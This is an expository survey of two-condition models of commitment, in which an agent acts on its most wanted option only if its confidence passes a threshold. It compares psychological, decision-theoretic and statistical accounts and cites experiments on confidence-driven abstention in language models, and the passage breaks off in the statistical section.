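# Two-condition models of commitment to action: motivation strength and confidence thresholds

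## The two conditions and the order in which they apply

Two-condition models of commitment describe how an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a computer program, weighs its options and settles on one. The agent commits when it wants one option more than the rest and is confident enough in that option to act on it. Someone who would love a job at a young company but doubts that the company will last the year meets the first condition but not the second, so they hold off for now and ask around. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all built versions of this idea, often using conflicting terms.

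*Motivation strength*, $m_i$, is a number for how much the agent wants option $i$, on a scale that allows comparison across options. *Confidence*, $c_i$, is the agent's probability that option $i$ is the right one. The *confidence threshold*, $\theta$, is the level of confidence below which the agent holds back. The two-condition rule is then:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i m_i, \qquad \text{act on } i^* \text{ if } c_{i^*} \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise hold back.}$$

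Holding back may mean waiting, gathering information, or *abstention* (choosing none of the substantive options). *Commitment* is the point at which the agent stops deliberating and settles on one option.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) puts the rule almost word for word into a prompt. The prompt told language models to pick an answer to a four-choice question, silently estimate the probability that it was correct, and give it only if that probability exceeded $T$ percent. Below $T$, the models were to output a "5" to choose to consult a better-informed model. In a quiz like this, the answer a model is most motivated to give is presumably the one it rates most probable, so motivation and confidence rank the options the same way, which avoids the difficulties that arise when the two rankings differ.

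Motivation strength can also have its own threshold for switching between motives, which is easy to confuse with $\theta$, the confidence threshold for acting at all. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes a simulated agent that weighs the importance of each of its needs and the success probability of its plans, then pursues the strongest motive. Another motive replaces the current one only if it is stronger by a set margin, which keeps the agent from constantly switching goals.

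### Confident of what?

Probability here means degree of belief, or *credence*. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences should change with evidence. Possibilities that the evidence rules out drop to zero, and the rest scale up until they sum to one. Credences also bear on action, such as betting. At a credence of 0.8 in a proposition, $80 is an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true.

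Being 80% confident can mean different things. In research on perception and quiz-like tasks, confidence usually means the chance that the chosen option is correct or best, and Kumaran and colleagues use the word this way. In research on motivation, it more often means the chance that acting will bring about what the agent wants. Kruglanski, Chernikova and Schori-Eyal (2014), in *From Readiness to Action*, call this *expectancy*, and in their dual-threshold model it must reach a minimum before a desire can become a goal.

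Confidence that an option is the best one can differ widely from expectancy, the confidence that it will succeed. A surgeon may be 95% sure that an operation is the best choice for a patient while giving it a 30% chance of working. A driver with two good roads home is nearly certain to arrive by either, but may have no better than even odds of picking the quicker one. If acting requires 0.8 confidence that the option is best, the surgeon acts and the driver doesn't, whereas a threshold of 0.8 on expectancy gives the opposite result.

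Studies of movement make a similar distinction. *Feeling lucky?*, a 2023 study, uses "sensorimotor confidence" only for a person's judgement of whether a goal-directed movement succeeded, not for confidence in what the person perceived. For example, a tennis player can be quite sure where the ball should go but much less sure of the stroke.

Economists sometimes use "confidence" in another sense, to mean how sure people are of the beliefs behind a choice. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, starts from the fact that people often base decisions on probability judgements they are not entirely sure of. For example, someone may judge that a firm has more than a 30% chance of failing, and hold that judgement firmly or with little confidence, a difference that a single number for the chance of being right does not capture.

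### Choosing first or filtering first

In this example, an agent has three options and a threshold of 0.80. An option counts as right if acting on it would succeed, so confidence and expectancy are the same.

| Option | Motivation strength | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

These confidences could not be credences that each option is the single best. Only one option can be the single best, so such credences sum to at most 1, and these sum to 2.45. At the betting prices above, an agent who held them would pay $245 for three bets of which at most one could return $100. A threshold above one half can therefore be passed by at most one option if confidence means "probably the best", but by any number of options if it means "likely to succeed".

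If the agent chooses the option it wants most before checking its confidence, it picks A, finds that its confidence is 0.60 rather than the required 0.80, and keeps deliberating. If it first discards every option below the threshold, it eliminates A and acts on B, which it wants more than C. The agent's wants, beliefs and threshold are the same in both cases, so the order of the two steps alone determines whether it acts.

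If the most wanted option passes the threshold, both procedures select it, because it is also the most wanted of the options that survive the filter. They differ only when the most wanted option fails and another passes, in which case only an agent that filters first acts. An agent that chooses first therefore never acts more often than one that filters first, and it acts only on its most wanted option.

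A higher threshold makes the choosing agent slower to act, while the filtering agent settles for options it wants less. At 0.60, both procedures lead to A. At 0.92, the filtering agent takes C, which it hardly wants, while the choosing agent still waits for A. Above 0.95, both wait.

An agent that chooses first would act on B immediately if A were unavailable, but an attractive, doubtful A can hold it up indefinitely if nothing raises its confidence in A. An agent that filters first avoids this problem, but it gives up on A even when a phone call would have settled the doubt. Choosing first makes more sense where waiting does little harm and is likely to be informative, and filtering first makes more sense where the agent has to act now. The term "two-condition rule" refers to choosing first, which is also the order that Kumaran and colleagues wrote into their prompt.

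### When waiting has a value of its own

The standard theory of rational choice has no separate confidence condition. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ measures how much the agent prefers outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent performs act $A$. The agent should take the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, a probability-weighted average of 4, so the walker should carry it.

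If motivation strength stands for the utility of success and failure counts as zero, the expected utilities of the three options are the products in the table, and A's is highest. With the same numbers, an agent that chooses and then checks will wait, one that filters and then chooses will act on B, and one that maximizes expected utility will act on A if it must act now.

Part of the reason is that the two-condition rule uses only the ranking of motivation strengths, while expected utility depends on the distances between them. The rule would have the agent wait whether A were worth 7 or 1,000. Under expected utility, A wins by a wide margin at 1,000, but at 7 its expected utility falls to 4.2 and it loses to B. In the umbrella case, changing the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 preserves their order, but leaving the umbrella at home then wins by 4.4 to 4.

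The other part of the reason is waiting, which an expected-utility agent values like any other option. Suppose a test would reveal for certain whether A will succeed, without changing anything about B. The agent has a 0.6 chance of learning that A will succeed and getting 10, and a 0.4 chance of learning that it will fail and falling back on B, worth 5.4. Testing first is therefore worth 8.16 on average, against 6 for acting on A at once. With the same 0.6 confidence in A, the agent should run the test if doing so uses up less than 2.16 of that value, and otherwise act on A immediately.

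*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) simulates an agent with a fixed number of time steps. At each step, the agent compares the utility of sampling again with the utility of committing. On the final step, another observation has no value, so uncertainty is no longer a reason to keep sampling.

*Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* (Lewis, 2023) uses the same thought to argue against the rule "Go with your best guess when you're confident enough." It argues that the decision to stop deliberating should depend on how far more thinking would move the guess. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that medical school is the right choice, and a gap year of reflection would shift it by 0.2 on average. The chance of a change of mind is about 30%, so the year may be worth taking. A year later the credence is 0.58, but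 another year would move it by only about 0.05, and the chance of a change of mind is 6%. It is now time to decide, even though confidence is slightly lower than before. No fixed threshold gives both verdicts, because any threshold low enough to allow action at 0.58 also allows it at 0.60.

Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, defends a view closer to the rule, mostly as an account of what people do. Standard economic models explain deferral by the information that the agent, or whoever takes over the decision, might have later. Hill points to investors who delegate to fund managers whose extra information does not justify the fee, and suggests that these investors pay because they are unsure how to invest.

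In Hill's model, more important decisions require more confidence. If one option is best under every probability assignment in the set for the required confidence level, the agent chooses it. If none is, the agent weighs the psychological discomfort of deciding while unsure against the disadvantages of deferring. When deferring would be worse, the agent decides using its best-guess probabilities. The two-condition rule alone has no such fallback, so an agent that follows it will wait however much it loses by waiting.

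Hill and Lewis conflict less than they appear to. People may well defer because they feel unsure, and Lewis complains that they often gain nothing by deferring.

### Policies, written and learned

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history the agent may face. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes it as a map $\pi$ from finite histories to probability distributions over actions. The two-condition rule becomes a policy once we specify how history determines $m$, $c$ and $\theta$. That policy puts all its probability on either the favourite or holding back. For agents built on language models, the policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters, and the actions are mostly pieces of text (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026).

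Designers can build a threshold into a learning agent. The agent in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2018) adds up evidence for each action and converts the totals $\nu_i$ into preferences that sum to one:

$$\rho_i = \frac{e^{\nu_i}}{\sum_j e^{\nu_j}}$$

The agent acts only when its preference for an action crosses a threshold, and otherwise keeps observing. This preference is a single number that represents both motivation and confidence. When two actions are equally well supported, neither preference can exceed 0.5, so the agent keeps waiting even if the evidence for both is strong.

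A *flexible learned policy* is one that training has produced without any built-in separation of wanting, confidence and threshold. Training adjusts the parameters so that behaviour scores better, and many internal arrangements might score equally well. The resulting policy can still resemble the rule. When Kumaran and colleagues offered the language model GPT-4o the option to abstain, with no numerical threshold in the prompt, it abstained about half the time at a confidence of 77%. The switch was gradual, with a rise of 0.1 in confidence cutting the probability of abstention by about 12 percentage points.

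Such a policy may contain the information that confidence requires without containing anything that works as a threshold. Cifuentes proves that a policy that performs close enough to optimally on a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, which an outsider can recover by querying the policy, much as one can infer a person's credences from their bets. The outsider offers the policy a choice between two goals, for instance that an action produces some result at most $k$ times in $n$ tries, or more than $k$ times. A capable policy favours the likelier goal, so the outsider can infer the result's probability from the value of $k$ at which the policy's preference flips. The proof does not require the policy to compare that probability with a cutoff before it acts.

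Behaviour alone also does not reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the negated reward function, with a planner that negates it back, is about as simple as the original pair. Confidence and threshold raise a smaller version of the same problem, because an agent that holds back may have low confidence and an ordinary threshold, or high confidence and a strict one.

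Commitment in a learned policy therefore has to be measured. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupts a model's written reasoning at many points and forces an answer each time. It dates commitment to the earliest point after which the model's preferred action never changes. The average probability of the model's final action rose gradually from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight, and it does not show that confidence reached any particular level.

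### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what a rule implies and under which assumptions it is the best one available, but not whether any agent follows it. Behavioural experiments can refute a model by showing that its predictions fail, but it is hard to establish cause and effect with them. *Confidence in action*, a 2021 study, found higher confidence on trials where people made a motor response than on trials where they did not. Moving may have raised their confidence, but the study could not rule out that they held still because they were unsure.

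Brain recordings can also show activity settling on one option before any movement begins, but they can't by themselves establish whether that activity causes the choice or only accompanies it.

In trained systems, researchers can change the suspected cause directly. Kumaran and colleagues added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the internal activity of the language model Gemma 3 27B. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from changed confidence in the answers and 26% from a change in how confidence translated into abstention. This is good evidence that confidence causes abstention in this model on four-choice questions. However, the prompt told the model to abstain when it saw no clearly correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether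 a trained system would abstain when in doubt without that instruction.

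## Psychological and philosophical theory: desire, expectancy and the end of deliberation

### Desire times expectancy

Before psychologists put thresholds into theories of motivation, they mostly multiplied. Clark Hull, who studied learning in rats, proposed in 1951 that an animal's tendency to respond equals drive (such as hunger) times habit times incentive (such as the food at the end of a runway). John Atkinson, who studied achievement in people, kept the product in 1964 but put expectancy where Hull had habit:

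$$T = M \times E \times I$$

Here $T$ is the tendency to act, $M$ the strength of the person's motive, $E$ the expectancy that the act will lead to the goal, and $I$ the incentive value of that goal. *On Motivational Readiness*, by Kruglanski, Chernikova and colleagues, treats Hull's habit as an implicit expectancy, since a rat that has often found food in a box may well expect food there.

In such a product, as in expected utility, strong desire can make up for doubt. Atkinson also thought that a harder task makes success more valuable. If $p$ is the probability of success, the incentive is $1-p$, and the tendency varies with $p(1-p)$. Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, gives the version that subtracts fear of failure from the need to achieve:

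$$T = (N_{\text{achieve}} - N_{\text{avoid failure}})\,p(1-p)$$

If the need to achieve exceeds the fear of failure by 8, the tendency is 2 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.72 at $p=0.9$, the same as at $p=0.1$. Rising confidence therefore makes a task less attractive once the odds are better than even. A confidence threshold cannot reproduce this, because more confidence can only help an option pass it.

### Always following the strongest tendency

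In 1970 Atkinson and David Birch added time. In their theory, the dynamics of action, a wish persists until something satisfies it and grows only while something prompts it. In Revelle's presentation, the tendency towards action $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \begin{cases} F_i - c_iT_i & \text{while the agent is doing } i\\ F_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $F_i$ is the strength of the prompting and $c_i$ measures how fast doing $i$ satisfies the wish. The agent always does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do. This is the two-condition rule without the confidence check.

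Suppose someone starts work with a tendency of 10 to work and 4 to eat. The prompting $F$ is 2 per hour for work and 1 per hour for food, and $c$ is 0.5 for both. While the person works, the tendency to work falls towards $F/c = 4$ and the tendency to eat rises. The two are equal after about 2.1 hours, and the person then goes to eat, even though the surroundings haven't changed.

The theory implausibly predicts that a person will switch rapidly between eating and working, because with the first bite the tendency to eat starts to fall and the tendency to work starts to rise. Revelle calls this "chatter". Atkinson and Birch prevented it by adding delays, reasonably assuming that eating does not immediately reduce the need to eat. Revelle instead gives actions momentum and lets an ongoing action suppress competing ones, which also removes the need for a separate rule that picks the strongest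 tendency.

In this theory, doubt takes the form of fear of failure, which delays an action without preventing it. The fear produces a tendency not to act, which the theory subtracts from the tendency to act. This resistance levels off, while an unexpressed wish keeps growing. If the wish grows by 1 an hour from zero and resistance stands at 5, the difference reaches 6 after eleven hours, instead of the six hours it would take without resistance. Revelle connects this with the prediction that anxiety hurts performance at the start of a task but not later. That may be right for exams, but many people carry a strong wish for years and never act on it because they see no way to fulfil it.

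### The dual-threshold model

Kruglanski and colleagues built their model partly for such cases. They define *motivational readiness* as the inclination to act in the service of a desire, whether or not any action follows. A starving prisoner can be intensely ready to eat with no hope of food, yet a product of motive and expectancy would put that readiness at zero. Their formula makes desire indispensable and lets expectancy amplify it:

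$$R = W^{E+1}, \qquad 0 \le E \le 1$$

$R$ is readiness, $W$ is the strength of the want and $E$ is expectancy. Readiness equals $W$ when there is no expectancy and $W^2$ when there is certainty. Without a want, readiness is zero whatever the expectancy.

Readiness becomes a goal only at a commitment point, where it must pass one threshold and expectancy another:

$$G = \begin{cases} f(R) & \text{if } R \ge R_t \text{ and } E \ge E_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

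$G$ is the strength of the goal, and $f$ is a function that rises with readiness. The table applies the model with a readiness threshold of 4 and an expectancy threshold of 0.3. Its last column gives the product of want and expectancy for comparison.

| Want | Expectancy | Readiness | Does a goal form? | Want × expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.6 | No, expectancy is too low | 0.4 |
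| 4 | 0.3 | 6.1 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.2 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.7 | No, readiness is too low | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Yes, just | 2.0 |

A person with a want of 4 and an expectancy of 0.1 is readier to act than one with a want of 2 and an expectancy of 0.9, but neither forms a goal. Multiplying want by expectancy ranks the cases differently. A want of 2 with an expectancy of 0.9 scores 1.8, while a want of 4 with an expectancy of 0.3 scores only 1.2, even though only the stronger want becomes a goal.

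Expectancy has its own threshold in this model and also raises readiness. At an expectancy of 0.3, want must reach 2.9 to bring readiness up to 4, whereas a want of 2 is enough at certainty. Kruglanski and colleagues are not quite consistent about where the other threshold lies. The text of their longer paper puts it on want itself, while the equations put it on readiness. If want had to reach 2.5 on its own, the last row of the table would not produce a goal. Their shorter paper resolves this by describing a threshold on readiness, to which both want and expectancy contribute.

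The model also differs from the two-condition rule because it involves no competition at the point of commitment. It applies to one want at a time, so a person with several wants can form several goals, and a hopeless passion for a film star does not block an attainable romance. This resembles filtering options before choosing among them. The model's expectancy is also broader than Atkinson's, because it is the person's probability of satisfying the want by any available means rather than the probability that a particular act will succeed. The model can therefore explain why a hungry traveller adopts the goal of eating, but not which restaurant the traveller chooses.

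### The scale of a want

The exponent causes a serious problem for wants between 0 and 1, because readiness then falls as expectancy rises, whereas Kruglanski and colleagues intend it to increase. With a want of 0.5, readiness is 0.5 when expectancy is 0 but 0.25 when expectancy is 1, so becoming certain of success halves the inclination to act. At a want of exactly 1, expectancy makes no difference.

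Requiring every want to exceed 1 would not be enough, because changing the units can still reverse the order of two options. A want of 4 with an expectancy of 0.1 gives a readiness of 4.6, and a want of 2 with an expectancy of 0.5 gives 2.8. In units a tenth the size, the same wants are 40 and 20, and the readiness values are 58 and 89, so the second option now ranks first. Multiplying want by expectancy avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies every product by the same factor.

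The formula also does not always give desire priority over expectancy. Kruglanski and colleagues hold that a strong want with low expectancy produces more readiness than a weak want with high expectancy. But under the formula, a want of 3 with an expectancy of 0.1 gives a readiness of 3.3, while a want of 2 with an expectancy of 1 gives 4.

An obvious repair is $R = W(1+E)$. It keeps readiness equal to the want when expectancy is zero, makes expectancy amplify wants of every size, and gives the same ranking in any units. It doesn't guarantee the priority of desire either, since a want of 3 with an expectancy of 0.1 scores 3.3, while a want of 2 with an expectancy of 1 scores 4.0. That guarantee would require a different function. The two thresholds work equally well with the repaired formula, so the problem with the exponent is no reason to reject them.

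Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, go further and deny that motivation is a single thing that causes behaviour. They argue that people construe it from regularities in what they feel and do. If so, motivation strength may be a useful summary of many mental computations, but finding its correct unit would explain little. The two-condition rule partly withstands this objection because it requires only a ranking of the options, whereas a readiness threshold requires an actual quantity.

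### Evidence for the parts

Most of the evidence for the dual-threshold model comes from older experiments that each tested one factor. Hungrier rats press a bar more, and sated animals nearly stop working for food. Higgins and colleagues told students that they had either an 80% or a 20% chance of later tasting more of a particular yogurt. Students given the higher chance thought the good yogurt tasted better and the bad one tasted worse. This suggests that expectancy intensifies reactions, but the study measured reactions to taste, not commitment to a goal.

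Overmier and Seligman's 1967 experiment comes closer to testing the expectancy threshold. Dogs new to a shock chamber quickly learned to escape. Dogs that had earlier received inescapable shocks in a harness mostly did not try. They presumably still wanted the shocks to stop but no longer expected anything to help, so on the dual-threshold model they had no goal of escaping. But Atkinson's product explains their passivity just as well, because it is also zero when expectancy is zero.

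The two theories make different predictions when expectancy is low but not zero. If commitment depends on the product of desire and expectancy, a strong enough desire will lead people to pursue even a very long shot, whereas under a fixed expectancy threshold it never will. People do buy lottery tickets, which is hard to explain with a fixed threshold. Kruglanski and colleagues give another difficult example, a castaway who is desperate to scream at a passing aeroplane but has no expectation that anyone will hear. Under their equations, the castaway cannot form the goal of being heard. A real castaway would surely scream anyway, since screaming takes little effort and the chance of being heard is never quite zero. This suggests that the expectancy people require depends on how much they would lose if the attempt failed, which is how statisticians derive thresholds.

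Desire and expectancy also influence each other. People often rate what they want as likelier, but they sometimes rate what they fear as likelier too. In one study, students heard that a quarter of them would receive an unexpected bill, and those short of money were more likely to predict that they would get one. Wishful thinking is a particular problem for any two-condition theory. It makes agents more confident in an option merely because they favour it, so the confidence check is weakest where they most need it.

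Kruglanski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested their model only piecemeal, and that it "would be important to test the model as a whole". Researchers could test for thresholds by varying want and expectancy independently and checking whether commitment changes suddenly at some level of expectancy. A smooth trade-off between the two would count against the thresholds.

### Why a committed goal may go nowhere

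Passing both thresholds isn't enough to produce action. Someone can sincerely have the goal of going to college but postpone it until their athletic career is over. Kruglanski and colleagues explain this gap with *cognitive energetics theory*, in which a driving force must at least match a restraining force before a person acts.

The potential driving force is the strength of the goal multiplied by the mental resources available. The restraining force grows with the demands of the task, the person's tendency to save effort, and the pull of other goals. Suppose the goal strength is 6, resources are at 0.5 of their maximum, and the restraining force is 4. The driving force is then 3, so the person does not act. If a night's sleep raises resources to 0.8, the driving force rises to 4.8 and the person acts, even though neither the want nor the expectancy has changed.

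Inaction is therefore poor evidence of low confidence. A student who hasn't started an essay may doubt that it can be any good, or may be fully committed but tired. The driving-force account also has a weakness, because an observer who freely estimates resources, effort and rival goals after the fact can use it to explain any failure to act. It needs independent measures of these quantities to make predictions.

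### Crossing the Rubicon

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987) separate the decision to pursue a goal from the start of action even more sharply. Their *Rubicon model* divides a course of action into four phases: deliberating, planning, acting and evaluating. They named it after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, committing himself to civil war. In the model, the crossing is the move from deliberating to planning, when a wish becomes a binding goal.

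While deliberating, people weigh how desirable and how feasible their wishes are. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, describe an urge to reach a conclusion, the *facit tendency*. The more thoroughly someone has considered the consequences, the less likely they are to discover anything new, and the stronger this tendency becomes. People decide once they reach a level of clarification set beforehand. That level is higher for important decisions and lower when information is hard to acquire and think through.

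This stopping rule sets a threshold on clarification, which is different from confidence. Someone choosing between two flats may have visited both, read both leases and talked to the neighbours, and still be only 55% sure which is better. Clarification is high because there is little left to find out. The model therefore comes close to Lewis's advice to stop deliberating when more thought would hardly change the answer.

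Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak (1990) found that people decided sooner if they first planned in detail how they would carry out one of the alternatives. Planning might have clarified which option was feasible. It might also have moved people towards commitment without helping them compare the options, which the model's stopping rule does not account for.

Another quantity, the *fiat tendency*, governs the start of action. It is the strength of a person's commitment to a goal multiplied by how suitable the present situation is for pursuing it. Suppose someone on a train has a commitment of 9 to finishing a report and 6 to phoning a friend. If the train's suitability is 0.4 for the report and 0.9 for the call, the fiat tendencies are 3.6 and 5.4, so the person phones the friend. The present situation counts as less suitable if a better opportunity is coming.

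In the Rubicon model, the strongest tendency wins, as it does for Atkinson and Birch, but only goals that people have already adopted compete. Deliberation ends when a threshold is reached, and people may then wait months for a suitable occasion to act. The two-condition rule treats the end of deliberation and the start of action as a single moment, so it fits answering a quiz question better than pursuing a career.

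### How deciding changes judgement

If crossing the Rubicon changes a person's task from choosing a goal to carrying it out, it should also change how they think. To test this, researchers put people into a *deliberative* or an *implemental* state of mind. For the deliberative state, participants list the good and bad consequences of making a change or leaving things alone in a personal problem they have not resolved. For the implemental state, they name five steps in a project they already intend to complete and write when, where and how they will take each one. Everyone then does an unrelated task.

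People in an implemental state remember more about other people's plans, while those in a deliberative state remember more about the pros and cons other people weigh. The effect on judgements of control is more striking. In Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989), participants pressed or did not press a button and watched whether a light came on. The light was random, so pressing made no difference. When it came on in 75% of trials, participants who had already decided which device to use greatly overestimated their control over it, while those who had yet to choose gave much lower estimates. When it came on in only 25% of trials, the failures were clear and both groups gave modest estimates.

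Having decided may not fully explain the result, since the participants who had made their choice were also told to produce as many lights as possible. The effect also seems to come from different states of mind on different measures. In Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), self-esteem averaged 41.1 in the implemental state, 41.8 in the control group and 37.6 in the deliberative state, so deliberating lowered self-esteem but planning did not raise it. However, people in the implemental state believed more strongly that they run less risk than their peers, scoring 9.7 against 6.0 and 6.1 in the other two groups.

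Some experiments have measured persistence, not just self-ratings. Brandstätter and Frank (2002) found that people in an implemental state persisted longer with a difficult puzzle but gave up sooner once a task looked impossible. In a study by Pösl (1994), an implemental state increased persistence when a goal was high in either desirability or feasibility and low in the other, but made no difference when both were high or both were low. A recent decision may therefore matter most when desire and expectancy differ, which is also where a two-condition theory has the most to explain.

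Achtziger and Gollwitzer report that these effects appear in people motivated by the prospect of success but not in those preoccupied with failure, and in people with low but not high social anxiety. In one study, women took fewer risks when deliberating than when planning, while men took more. The effects also tend to fade with time unless people keep receiving feedback on their performance.

If deciding makes people more optimistic, the confidence they report afterwards is partly a result of commitment, and a researcher who used it to estimate the confidence threshold in the two-condition rule would set the threshold too high. Someone who reports 85% confidence after choosing a job may have been only 65% confident when they chose it.

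### A computational Rubicon

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, introduced a simulation of the brain based on a similar idea. Before the simulated agent commits to a goal, it is conservative and looks for the best ratio of benefit to cost. Afterwards, it gives extra weight to whatever brings that goal closer.

Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon* describes how an agent commits to a plan. The agent explores until it notices a cue for something useful, such as food. It then puts together a possible plan and weighs the benefit against effort, risk and uncertainty. Urgency affects how long this takes. If the plan as a whole is above threshold, the agent locks the plan, its expected outcome and its estimated demands into working memory. It later compares its progress with these estimates, and may give up or try harder if progress is slower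 or more uncertain than expected.

In the simulation, uncertainty is only one of the factors that lower an action's overall value, so a sufficiently attractive outcome can make up for it. The simulation has a single threshold on overall value and no separate minimum for expectancy, which makes it closer to Atkinson's model than to Kruglanski's.

Valuing a goal more highly after committing to it prevents chatter, or repeated switching between goals. Suppose an agent rates two goals at 6 and 5, picks the 6, and then values it at 9 because it is committed. If the rival then rises from 5 to 7, the agent keeps its goal, though it would have switched if it still rated that goal at 6. Steady pursuit matters because small lapses add up over a long plan. An agent with a 5% chance of departing from its plan at each of 20 steps completes them all without a departure only about 36% of the time. Wholehearted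 effort also makes failure more informative, since someone who barely tried cannot tell whether the plan was bad.

Commitment can make an agent pass up better opportunities while it pursues its goal. This is why the simulated agent chooses cautiously, and O'Reilly and colleagues explain procrastination the same way. They also see it as a reason to prefer short goals, which commit the agent only briefly. People do seem to stay with their goals too long. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had participants choose repeatedly between continuing with a goal and abandoning their progress for something better, and report strong perseveration. That fits an evaluation that changes after commitment, although reluctance to lose progress would produce much the same result. O'Reilly and colleagues say that their simulation demonstrates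 "basic sufficiency", meaning that mechanisms of this kind can work, but it remains open whether brains use them.

### Deciding while still unsure

Much of this theory treats deliberation as a way of removing uncertainty, with a decision following once enough of it is gone. Hall (2023), in *Uncertainty and the act of making a difficult choice*, objects that people facing hard choices often resolve their indecision while still uncertain, because further deliberation isn't worth the effort.

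Hall distinguishes evaluating what to do from evaluating whether to keep deliberating. The second evaluation compares the value of reducing uncertainty with the drawbacks of deliberating longer. Arguments for or against the options affect it only by changing how uncertain the agent is. Someone who forces a decision therefore accepts more uncertainty than before, without pushing towards either option.

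Hall compares this to a cross-Channel swimming relay between Oxford and Cambridge, whose rules treat any gap of under two minutes as a dead heat. The 2014 race ended in a dead heat, but Cambridge would have won with the same times if the rule had not existed. Similarly, an agent can go from undecided to decided without new evidence by requiring a smaller lead.

The objection is largely a threshold model with a movable threshold. An experiment with macaques that Hall discusses gives some support to this idea. The animals judged whether a display was dense or sparse, gained a token for each correct answer, and lost all their tokens for a wrong one. They could also cash out instead of answering. Two macaques averaged 82% accuracy with one token at risk and 98% with seven, so they apparently demanded more certainty when they had more to lose.

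However, Lewis's argument still applies to a threshold that depends only on the stakes and the loss from delay. Suppose two people are choosing between jobs, and the right choice is worth 10 more than the wrong one. Both are 60% sure which job is right, and each would lose 0.5 by inquiring for another week. For one, the week would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 70%, a gain worth 1, so that person should continue. The other has little left to find out and would reach only 61%, a gain worth 0.1, so that person should choose now. Since they should act differently despite having the same confidence, stakes and loss from delay, the threshold must also depend on how much the agent can still expect to learn.

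The Rubicon model can explain why someone with no more questions stops deliberating at only 60% confidence, because they have reached a high level of clarification. It explains decisions under a sudden deadline less well. If an employer demands an answer by noon, the candidate may still have plenty to find out, and would keep thinking past noon if the required level of clarification were fixed beforehand. To cover both cases, the required level has to fall as delay does more harm.

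A threshold model can accommodate Hall's account of when people stop deliberating, provided that the threshold is set independently of the decision. If a researcher sets it at whatever confidence someone had when they stopped, the model will fit any choice without predicting it. If the researcher instead derives the threshold from measured stakes, penalties for delay and rates of learning, the model can turn out to be wrong, for instance if people decide just as quickly when offered more time without penalty.

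Threshold models have a harder time explaining what Nahmias, in *Close Calls and the Confident Agent*, calls "close calls", in which people have deliberated and still don't know what they really want. The two-condition rule applies the confidence threshold to the strongest motivation, and in a close call there may not be one. Lowering the threshold allows the agent to act with less confidence, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. Hall mentions that unconscious reasons, random noise in the brain or a coin toss might settle the matter, and leaves open whether someone who tries to end their indecision always can.

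## Statistical theory: how costs and benefits set the confidence threshold

### Gains, losses and the value of waiting

Psychologists usually estimate a confidence threshold from behaviour, but statisticians can derive one from what the agent stands to gain and lose. Suppose acting gains $B$ if the chosen option is right and loses $L$ if it is wrong, while waiting is worth zero. An agent with confidence $c$ then gets $cB-(1-c)L$ from acting, on average. This is at least zero when

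$$c \ge \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

If a right choice gains $B = 1$ and a wrong one loses $L = 4$, the threshold is 0.8. At a confidence of 0.9, acting is worth 0.5 on average, and at 0.7 it is worth −0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $B$, so multiplying both by ten leaves it at 0.8.

The macaques that Hall discusses faced a choice of this kind, because each answer risked all their tokens to gain one more. If every token is equally valuable and cashing out keeps them all, the threshold with $n$ tokens at risk is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 with one token and 0.875 with seven. The animals' accuracy was above the threshold in both cases. This fits the theory reasonably well, because the trials they accepted would include many on which their confidence was far above the threshold.

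Waiting usually has some value, positive or negative. If that value is $w$, the threshold becomes $(L+w)/(L+B)$. With the same gain and loss, the threshold rises to 0.9 if waiting is worth 0.5 ($w = 0.5$) and falls to 0.6 if waiting does 1 unit of harm ($w = -1$).

### Treating a patient who may be ill

Doctors often have to decide on treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. Here, treating is right if the patient has the disease. Pauker and Kassirer defined the benefit $B$ as how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm $H$ as how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the probability of disease at which the two courses are equally good:

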